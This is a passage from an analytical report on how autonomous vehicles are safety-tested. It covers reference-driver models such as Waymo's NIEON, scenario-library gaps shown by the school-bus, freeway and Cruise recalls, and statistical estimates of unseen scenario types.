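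where E is efficiency out of 100 and the other scores are out of 10. A collision, leaving the road or a takeover by the safety driver reduces the safety score to zero. A vehicle that completes the scenario gets 30 points for efficiency, plus up to 70 depending on its time compared with a steady 25 km/h. One that averages half that speed gets 65, which lowers its total by 19%. The formula therefore penalises a vehicle for slowing down beside parked cars, though far less than for a crash.

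Nine teams passed all 15 scenarios, but their total scores ranged from 79 to 89. Their efficiency scores ranged from 67 to 87, so speed largely decided the ranking among teams that had not crashed. A regulator would probably want a different weighting. Each team had only one run, so the results don't show whether a team would pass the same scenario twice. Zhang and colleagues want to make the virtual traffic more realistic by using richer models of how people drive and interact.

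### Public roads

Public roads are the only test setting where everything is real, but testers cannot arrange for a child to step into the road. Even easily avoided conflicts with hidden road users were rare in the recordings that Ma and colleagues searched. If a conflict with a 1.5-second window occurred once in 1,000 hours of driving, a test vehicle driven 40 hours a week would encounter one about every six months on average, and testers could not repeat it.

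The European regulation therefore uses road tests for things a vehicle will reliably encounter, such as junctions, roundabouts, speed-limit signs and roadworks, and runs the collision tests on a track. Road tests need a way to score situations that recur by chance. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) scores each occurrence separately, removes the lowest 10% of the results, or at least one, and averages the rest. This makes the score less sensitive to bad luck, but the rule is questionable for safety. If a vehicle yields to nine pedestrians and fails to yield to the tenth, the average leaves out the failure, although the protocol deducts separate penalty points for certain driving errors.

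Developers can get more from ordinary driving through silent running, often called shadow mode. New software runs in a vehicle that a person or an older version is driving. It receives live sensor data and makes decisions, but the vehicle does not carry them out. A fleet can safely find false alarms this way by recording every moment when the new software would have braked hard for no reason. Like log replay, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened after the new software's first different decision. If the human driver slows to 20 km/h beside the parked cars, the new software never has to deal with the child at the speed it would have chosen.

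Test drives with a safety driver also produce disengagements, in which the driver takes over or the system hands back control. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose the safety driver brakes as soon as the child appears, but in the simulation the ADS starts braking after 0.6 seconds and stops 1.8 metres short of the child. The takeover then seems unnecessary. But if the real delay would have been 0.8 seconds, the vehicle would have hit the child at about 9 km/h. The child in the recording may also have stopped walking because the car braked early. Engineers therefore have to repeat the simulation with different delays and with a child who keeps walking, and count the takeover as unnecessary only if the vehicle stops before reaching the child in every run.

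## Deciding whether the vehicle should have avoided the collision

Judging a run only by whether the vehicle collided would fail vehicles for crashes that no driver could have avoided. For example, a robotaxi waiting at a red light can do almost nothing about a driver who runs into it from behind. The same rule would also pass vehicles that came far too close to a collision. The second part of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* tested the software Autoware.Universe with a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane. It passed, with no collision in 252 runs. In 84 of them it never stopped, and in the closest it went by with 24 centimetres to spare.

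Other collisions, which Ma and colleagues label Anticipatory, are avoidable only if the driver slows down before there is anything to react to. Excusing these collisions would also excuse a vehicle that drove too fast past a row of parked cars, but a tester who counts them as failures has to specify how slowly the vehicle should have been going.

Regulators and developers often decide whether a vehicle should have avoided a collision by comparing it with a reference driver, a model of a human driver whose result in the same scenario is the pass mark. UN Regulation 157 includes two such models for motorway driving. Waymo has built its own, which also covers city traffic.

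### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", meaning that the modelled driver is sober, awake and always watching the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which Waymo first released in 2022, that no real person drives like this all the time. But the model's reactions aren't superhuman, because they come from recordings of real drivers who were paying attention.

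The careful driver in Regulation 157 always takes the same time to react. Real drivers react faster when a situation changes quickly, so NIEON's response time depends on how fast the surprise builds up. Someone following a car on an open road expects it to keep going. If its brake lights come on, the driver brakes once there is enough evidence against that expectation. Brake lights are expected when a car approaches a red traffic light, so the response time is not counted from when they come on.

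To get numbers, analysts watch recordings of conflicts and mark the first surprising sign and the moment when the danger has become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. In rear-end conflicts, the second moment comes when the angle that the car ahead fills in the driver's view is growing by 0.05 radians per second. Waymo's researchers fitted a line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes:

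response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, and the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and 15 metres from the following driver's eyes. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the ramp-up time is about 0.8 seconds and the modelled driver responds after 1.0 second. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², the ramp-up time is 1.9 seconds and the modelled driver responds after 1.5 seconds.

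The line is only a rough average. Response times varied a good deal among drivers with the same ramp-up time, especially when the danger built up slowly, while NIEON uses a single value. Marking the videos also takes judgement. Two analysts marked each one and had to discuss a disagreement only if it reached 0.3 seconds. For other kinds of conflict, Waymo has defined the two moments separately and fitted models to more data.

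Once the modelled driver responds, deceleration increases by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes 0.28 seconds. Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result. This gives the model an advantage over a human, who has to choose one without knowing the outcome.

Until the conflict begins, NIEON does not drive at all. It takes over at the speed and position that the ADS had chosen.

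Researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since proposed a single model of how people avoid collisions, in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025). Active inference is a neuroscience theory that explains behaviour as an attempt to keep surprise low.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Before Waymo started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it compared its system with NIEON in more than 13,000 simulated scenarios. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. In every scenario, another road user does something surprising and the system has to respond urgently. That road user was a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of the scenarios.

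Most scenarios start on a test track, where staff act out the encounter at a safe distance while a Waymo car records it. Engineers then replay the sensor data in simulation and can change the other road user's position or speed to make a collision likely. They use fully synthetic scenes for situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light rail.

Kusano and colleagues sort the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other party, and also into two large groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the ADS must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on two counts:

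- **Collisions.** These exclude contacts while the ADS vehicle is stationary and those that involve only its rear.
- **Serious injury events.** These are collisions in which the predicted chance of a serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for a collision between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, and 1.5% for a child.

For pedestrians and cyclists, NIEON also gets a shorter response time, which makes the pass mark stricter.

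Because similar scenarios are grouped together, the ADS can do worse than NIEON in one scenario and make up for it in a similar one, but it cannot make up for hitting pedestrians by avoiding cars. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat NIEON in every variation, which seems fair because NIEON always swerves the right way.

A group full of very easy or hopeless scenarios would be useless, because every driver would get the same result. The engineers therefore run NIEON with several response times and add scenarios to any group in which the slower versions do not crash significantly more often than the faster ones. Since they choose scenarios for their difficulty and do not weight them by exposure, the results cannot give a crash rate.

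Waymo's system met the criterion, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly it passed. They do report that a new release had more simulated collisions than the old one, even though it braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians. The old release had braked lightly and passed close by them. The engineers considered the new behaviour more cautious and left it unchanged because it still met the criterion. They may well have been right, but if so, the collision count ranked the two releases in the wrong order.

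Kusano and colleagues also checked whether the library had gaps. They reviewed 419 collisions simulated from moments when a safety driver had taken over on the road, and 106 of them (25%) were unlike anything in the library. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. The engineers added scenarios to cover them. Waymo has since used the tests to evaluate new software releases (Waymo, 2022).

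The tests leave out sensor failures and conflicts that the ADS itself starts, which Waymo examines by other methods. They also don't cover what happens after the initial conflict, such as when the ADS stops for a pedestrian and the car behind runs into it.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Arizona

Waymo has also tried its system on fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. The researchers left out vehicles such as heavy trucks and motorcycles, roads that had changed too much since the crash, and roads with limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes, in which they replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system.

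In 52 simulations, the system replaced the initiator, the driver whose surprising action led to the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. That is less impressive than it sounds, because an ADS that obeys traffic lights and speed limits and stays in its lane will not repeat most of these mistakes. The 39 simulations in which it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react, were harder:

| Result with Waymo's system as responder | Simulations |
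|---|---|
| Avoided without an emergency manoeuvre | 20 |
| Avoided by emergency braking or steering | 12 |
| Collision, but with a lower risk of serious injury | 4 |
| Unchanged, because another vehicle hit it from behind | 3 |

In the later study, Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON on the 16 emergencies in the middle two rows. NIEON avoided 10 of the collisions and removed 84% of the risk of serious injury, while Waymo's system avoided 12 and removed 93%. Both avoided all seven collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles. The other nine were at intersections, where Waymo's system avoided five and NIEON avoided three. In all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, another vehicle turned left across its path, and in three of those NIEON had not begun to respond when the vehicles collided.

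A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. But Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, which would happen only once in 64 times if the two were equally good. The six crashes are very similar, so they are weaker evidence than six unrelated ones. Waymo also tested its own software against its own model in its own simulator, and the reconstructions relied heavily on police records. However, Waymo started from every fatal crash in the city over ten years, which left little room to pick easy ones.

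The 20 is probably the most important number in the table. In more than half of the responder crashes that the system could have avoided, it never needed to react quickly, because it had kept to the speed limit or slowed early enough. NIEON cannot measure this kind of driving because it inherits that driving from the ADS. In one crash, the real driver had been going just below the speed limit. Waymo's system drove at the limit, so NIEON started faster than the real driver and had a slightly higher risk of serious injury.

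### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency used video from a school security camera and the robotaxi.

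The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left at a stop sign and drove north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). In the oncoming lane, five cars were queuing for the same stop sign. The girl got out of the last car, on the side away from the robotaxi. She went round the front of the car and ran or walked quickly across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services.

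Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, presumably NIEON, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its safety benefit.

The difference in impact speed matters a lot for the girl, but it comes from a small difference in braking time. A car that brakes from 17 mph the way NIEON does hits at 6 mph if it starts braking 4.1 metres before the point of impact, and at 14 mph if it starts 2.1 metres before. At 17 mph, it covers the 2 metres between those points in about 0.25 seconds. The estimate for the human driver is therefore very sensitive to the assumed response time. Someone who responded 0.2 seconds sooner would have hit the girl at about 8 mph, and someone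 0.2 seconds slower at almost 17 mph. Waymo's 14 mph is plausible, but its statement doesn't include the response time or a margin of error.

The two federal agencies describe the street differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation five days after the crash, reports that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB describes cars waiting in a queue. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable, since it came five weeks later and draws on video. The difference could matter for testing, because software that slows down beside parked vehicles may treat a queue as ordinary traffic. A careful driver outside a school at that hour would expect children to get out of both double-parked and queued cars.

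The NTSB also places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The robotaxi was therefore well under the limit where it hit the girl. At 17 mph, it would have left the 15 mph zone only 1.6 seconds earlier, but the NTSB does not give its speed in that zone.

The robotaxi might have avoided the girl if it had been travelling two miles per hour slower. If it braked as NIEON does, it began braking about 4.1 metres from her, and from 15 mph it would have stopped in 3.6 metres. This is a rough estimate from the published speeds. A slower car would also have arrived later, and the girl might have cleared its path by then. She came from the robotaxi's left and had almost crossed when she made contact with its right headlight.

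NHTSA is examining whether the robotaxi showed appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how the system behaves around school zones, including whether it obeys the speed limit, and what Waymo did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

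### Koopman's objection

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that Waymo made the wrong comparison. Waymo's model starts when the child appears and compares how soon the robotaxi and a modelled driver would have braked. A careful and competent driver would already have noticed the school, the time of day and the stationary cars, and slowed down. A child coming out between cars at school drop-off is not an exotic event, he writes. A careful driver may therefore be able to avoid a crash that the modelled driver could not.

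Koopman makes the same point about a crash six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi struck a car door as the driver opened it. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, for instance because someone had just parked, and moved over or slowed down. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

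The earlier example of the child behind the parked car shows how serious the problem could be for a pass mark. The ADS passes 1 metre from the parked cars, and the child walks out at 5 km/h. In the table, NIEON takes over at the speed the ADS has chosen and responds after 0.63 seconds, the response time for a sudden rear-end conflict. Waymo may use a different value for pedestrians.

| Speed the ADS has chosen | What NIEON does |
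|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops 1.8 m before the child's path |
| 40 km/h | Stops 0.2 m before it |
| 50 km/h | Hits the child at 22 km/h |
| 60 km/h | Hits the child at 35 km/h |

An ADS that drives past at 40 km/h has to avoid the child, but one that drives past at 50 km/h may hit the child and still match the reference driver. This makes the test easier for an ADS that approaches faster, whereas a safety test should reward approaching more slowly.

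Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo acknowledge that the comparison covers only what happens once a conflict has emerged, and that NIEON does not account for skills such as managing hidden areas. They suggest a second reference model for the earlier phase. Waymo does not rely on NIEON alone to approve its software, and the 20 Arizona crashes that its system avoided without an emergency suggest that it drives cautiously in many situations. In track tests, Waymo's engineers also found that their car slowed for parked cars when the test did not call for it.

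In Santa Monica, the Waymo car was going 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. It might have been driving cautiously or still accelerating after its turn. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Koopman is right that the 14 mph figure cannot show that the robotaxi drove carefully, but that doesn't mean it drove carelessly. The comparison assumes the human driver was going at the robotaxi's speed, while real drivers on that street might have been going at 10 mph or at 25. An attentive driver might well have stopped in time at 10 mph, but at 25 mph would have hit the girl much harder than Waymo's model predicts. A fair comparison needs measurements of how fast careful people drive past that school at drop-off time.

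In *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), Koopman called the NIEON driver model a sensible goal, partly because it ends the argument over which human to compare with, such as a tired teenager or a rested professional. But he objected that a safe ADS must also avoid mistakes that people rarely make, and reconstructed human crashes do not test for those.

### Putting a number on anticipation

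A reference driver for the earlier phase would need a rule for how much to slow down and when. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contains a simple one, which its researchers use to produce training examples:

1. The driver approaches at the speed in the recording, then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to reach 4 m/s (14 km/h) before the front of the car is level with the near end of the obstacle.
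2. The driver holds that speed while passing the hidden area.
3. If a pedestrian comes into view, the driver reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 m/s².
4. If nobody appears, the driver speeds up again at 1.5 m/s².

Each scenario with a pedestrian has a matching scenario without one, and the driver approaches in exactly the same way in both. This matters because nobody can know in advance whether a pedestrian will be there.

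At 4 m/s, this driver needs 3 metres to react and stop. The robotaxi in Santa Monica was about 4 metres from the girl when it began to brake, according to the estimate above. So a human who followed the rule would probably have stopped in time, even with slower reactions than the robotaxi's.

The rule would be hard to apply everywhere. On a street where traffic moves at 40 km/h, slowing down for a single parked van adds about 3.5 seconds. Beside an unbroken row of parked cars, the driver would never speed up, and 100 metres would take 25 seconds instead of 9. The planner with phantom road users that Ma and colleagues tested has a similar problem, since it brakes at up to 5 m/s² for road users who may not be there. Neither the rule nor the planner accounts for the clues that Koopman lists. A careful driver slows down more outside a school at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight, and a pass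 mark would have to reflect that difference.

### A "competent and careful" driver

The UN rules of June 2026 require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver in crash statistics. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, connects "careful" with perceiving risks in time and treats "competent" as a separate requirement. Under this reading, a vehicle that brakes instantly but does not slow down outside a school could be competent without being careful.

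The rules do not prescribe a model of this driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording for the official guidance, which treats the driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers would have to explain how they define and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They could use one or more approaches, and none is presumed better than another. If they use data on real drivers, they would have to select and process it appropriately, which presumably means not using a sample made up largely of speeding drivers.

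The proposed examples include approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour. In a reference-driver approach, a manufacturer could run a model like NIEON through thousands of scenarios. In a behavioural approach, it might set out what a careful driver does near a school, such as passing a queue at no more than 15 km/h, and show that its vehicle does the same. The robotaxi in Santa Monica might pass a reference-driver test but fail a behavioural one.

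Letting manufacturers choose the approach makes sense because no existing model covers both anticipation and emergency reactions in all kinds of traffic, but it also lets them choose the one that suits their vehicle best. When an approach compares the vehicle with a reference driver, the assessor should check how fast that driver was going when the danger appeared, and whether a careful person would have chosen that speed.

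## What scenario libraries miss

When an autonomous vehicle fails on a public road, its developer needs to know whether the scenario library included the situation. If not, the developer needs to search more widely for scenarios; otherwise, it needs to improve the software or make the test stricter. Developers rarely publish their libraries, so outsiders have to infer what they contain from recall reports, investigations and the companies' own explanations.

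It is sometimes easy to infer whether developers had anticipated a hazard. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in May 2026 because, on faster roads, a vehicle that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The developers had evidently thought of floods, because the software could detect them, but its response was wrong.

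### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this well-known rule in the autumn of 2025.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was supposed to wait for school buses, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two aims caused no trouble together until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting robotaxi was blocking the bus and made it drive on while the stop arm was still out.

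A test that ended when the robotaxi stopped would have missed this fault. The test has to run until the bus retracts its arm and include positions in which the robotaxi could seem to be blocking the bus. Engineers who change the prediction software also have to rerun tests of rules that appear unrelated to prediction.

Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, three days before the first of 12 traffic citations. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall in December. No collisions had occurred.

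Waymo's driverless taxis continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. The city's school district had counted 19 violations, including five after Waymo assured it that updates were in place, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

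One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty robotaxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix to the software's priorities could hardly have prevented this, because the robotaxi acted on a person's wrong answer. A library that tests only the vehicle leaves out the remote assistant. Testers would also need to deliberately give the vehicle wrong answers and check whether it drives past a stop arm that its own sensors can detect.

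In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, which is strong evidence that the fix was incomplete, but not that it was useless. The faulty software was on the road for about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards could be as long as a year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before and 30 in the 38 school weeks after. Most would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.8. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA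 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The article also quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, though a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that the cars may also have had trouble recognising the signals. If so, the single scenario "robotaxi passes school bus" had at least three causes, and the first fix dealt mainly with one of them.

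### Closed freeways

Roadworks change a road after it has been mapped. In April 2026, six Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second reason resembles the school-bus fault, where one sensible aim also overrode another.

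Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Their new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow down if the vehicle might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and to Bay Area freeways around the end of July, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

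On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. An officer had to swerve in front of the robotaxi to slow it down, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

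Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, said the Highway 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway rides in every city. Within days, it issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One is for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other is for not staying stopped when police direct traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway recall followed 11 entries and had no final fix in late November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

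Roadworks have their own layer in the six-layer scheme, and European rules include them in road tests, so the gap was more likely at the logical level, in the range of layouts. American guidelines allow cones along a closed lane to stand about 40 metres apart on a 65 mph road. A car can change lanes through a gap that long without touching a cone, so software that treats cones only as obstacles will find a clear path. The software has to interpret the whole row as a barrier. A test with cones straight across the ego vehicle's lane would not check this.

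The traffic break may really have been missing from the scenario library, although only Waymo can confirm that. Software that considers only positions and speeds would treat a patrol car holding back traffic as a slow vehicle to overtake.

### A power cut across San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in the street, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

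Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its vehicles treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and by Waymo's count they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the vehicles sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

Suppose 40 remote assistants can each answer two requests from vehicles a minute, or 80 in total. On an ordinary day, 20 requests arrive each minute and no vehicle waits. If an outage raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait two and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

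Testers cannot find this problem with a scenario that has a single ego vehicle. Each robotaxi could pass the dark-signal test repeatedly, because the assistant answers immediately in the test. Testers would have to simulate the fleet, the staff and the phone network together. Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and would adapt them to its present scale. It also planned to send its vehicles information about ongoing outages so that they could proceed with fewer requests.

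New California rules let emergency officials send a company an electronic request for its vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A single-vehicle test cannot cover this task, because fifty robotaxis leaving the same few streets at once could easily get in one another's way.

### After the first impact

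Most collision scenarios end at the moment of contact, but in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the worst part came later. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

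Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers and found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a minor side impact. A camera on the robotaxi's left side showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

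Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after certain collisions. The company already had rules for what to do after a collision, but it had missed the scenario in which the vehicle loses sight of the person it hit. A test of this scenario has to start where a conventional test stops, with somebody under or beside the vehicle and the software unable to determine with certainty what has happened. The criterion for passing also differs, since the safest action may be to stay still until a person has checked.

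### Estimating how much remains unseen

Engineers can estimate how often something new will happen without knowing what it will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Sort N recorded events into types, and let N₁ be the number of types that appear exactly once. Then

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N.

If 500 types appear exactly once in a log of a million events, about one in 2,000 future events will be of a type not yet in the log.

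The reason is fairly intuitive. Take one event out of the log at random and pretend that it comes next. It is new to the rest of the log only if it was the sole example of its type, and 500 of the million events fit that description. In symbols, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁ / N is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹,

which is exactly the chance that the last of N events is of a type absent from the N − 1 before it.

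Even if only one event in 2,000 is of a new type, a large fleet would encounter new types often. If Waymo's vehicles logged one event worth sorting every 100 miles, four million miles a week would yield 40,000 events, about 20 of them of new types. That weekly number should fall as the log grows, provided that the assumptions hold.

**Future events must come from the same mixture as the log.** A new city, a snowy winter or a new software release breaks this assumption. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo's school-bus violations in October 2025, it noted that the company's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding two million a week, and inferred that earlier similar incidents were likely. NHTSA was right, but by Waymo's account the fault had appeared only with the August software, so nearly all of those 100 million miles provided no evidence about it.

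**Events must be independent.** Robotaxis in a fleet share their software and often their routes, so five of them can miss the same ramp closure. In the spring of 2026, six vehicles missed ramp closures and seven drove between cones. If we count vehicles, neither type occurs exactly once, so N₁ is zero and the formula predicts no new types. If we count dates, driving between cones occurs only once, so the estimate is above zero. Three dates are far too few for a useful figure, but analysts should still count occasions rather than vehicles, because counting vehicles will make the estimate too low.

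Analysts have to define scenario types before they count them, preferably by whether the vehicle would need to respond differently. If "roadworks" is one type, the cones in May were not new, but if every layout of cones is its own type, almost every construction zone is new. Analysts also have to notice the event, which they could miss because a vehicle that drives smoothly into a closed lane may record nothing unusual.

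The formula doesn't measure harm. The one new event in 2,000 could be as harmless as a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement or as serious as a pedestrian under the car.

### When is a library complete?

Another approach uses the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to collect a full set of cards. In 2019, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues applied it to driving to estimate how much recorded traffic a developer needs before its list of scenario types is probably complete.

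If K types of event are equally common, it takes about K × (ln K + 0.58) events on average to see them all. For 1,000 types, that is roughly 7,500 events. Seeing the first 500 types takes only about 700 events, while the last type alone takes 1,000 on average. A library that grows quickly at first can therefore still be far from complete.

Real situations are not equally common, and the rarest ones determine the total. If each of the K types has a probability of at least p, the number of events needed for a 95% chance of a complete list is at most about

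n = ln(K / 0.05) / p.

For 1,000 types of which the rarest occurs once in a million events, the developer needs about 9.9 million events (n). But K and p depend on types nobody has seen yet, so the developer has to assume them, and the result is better stated as a conditional. If no more than 1,000 types occur at least once in a million events, a developer with 9.9 million well-sorted events can claim that its list probably includes all of them, but it can't claim anything about rarer types.

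### The heavy tail

Koopman argued in 2018 that the rarer types could matter more than all the others. A distribution has a heavy tail if very rare types are so numerous that together they make up a large share of events. One of his examples compares two vehicles that both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Engineers test each vehicle for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

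| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Nearly all | 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

Both test programmes cost the same and find about 1,000 surprises, but the first makes the vehicle thousands of times safer and the second makes it 1% safer.

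The argument depends on which column is closer to reality, and the developer's own records can help show which. In the first column, each kind of surprise occurs about ten times, so N₁ is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises occur only once, so by the Good–Turing formula about 99% of the next surprises would be new.

Public records give mixed evidence for a heavy tail. Waymo's school-bus and freeway failures recurred many times, so they were common failures, not part of a heavy tail. But common failures are more likely to lead to recalls and news reports, so public records would contain many of them even if the tail were heavy. The Cruise crash fits Koopman's argument better. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about five million miles without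 a driver, so its chance of at least one such collision was between 5% and 39%. If a hundred other possible crashes are as rare as that, a fleet will have one of them every 100,000 to a million miles.

A vehicle may still safely handle a situation that is missing from the library. One that stops for any large object in its path, for example, does not need separate scenarios for a sofa, a horse and a fallen tree. Koopman's surprises are by definition the situations that the vehicle handles unsafely, so their number depends on how well its software copes with unfamiliar things. A developer can measure this by leaving whole types of scenario out of training and then testing the vehicle on them.

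### Passing the test without learning the lesson

A library can also mislead when it contains the right scenario, because engineers may tune the vehicle to the particular version in the test. This has happened in car crash testing. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating on the passenger side, and some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested.

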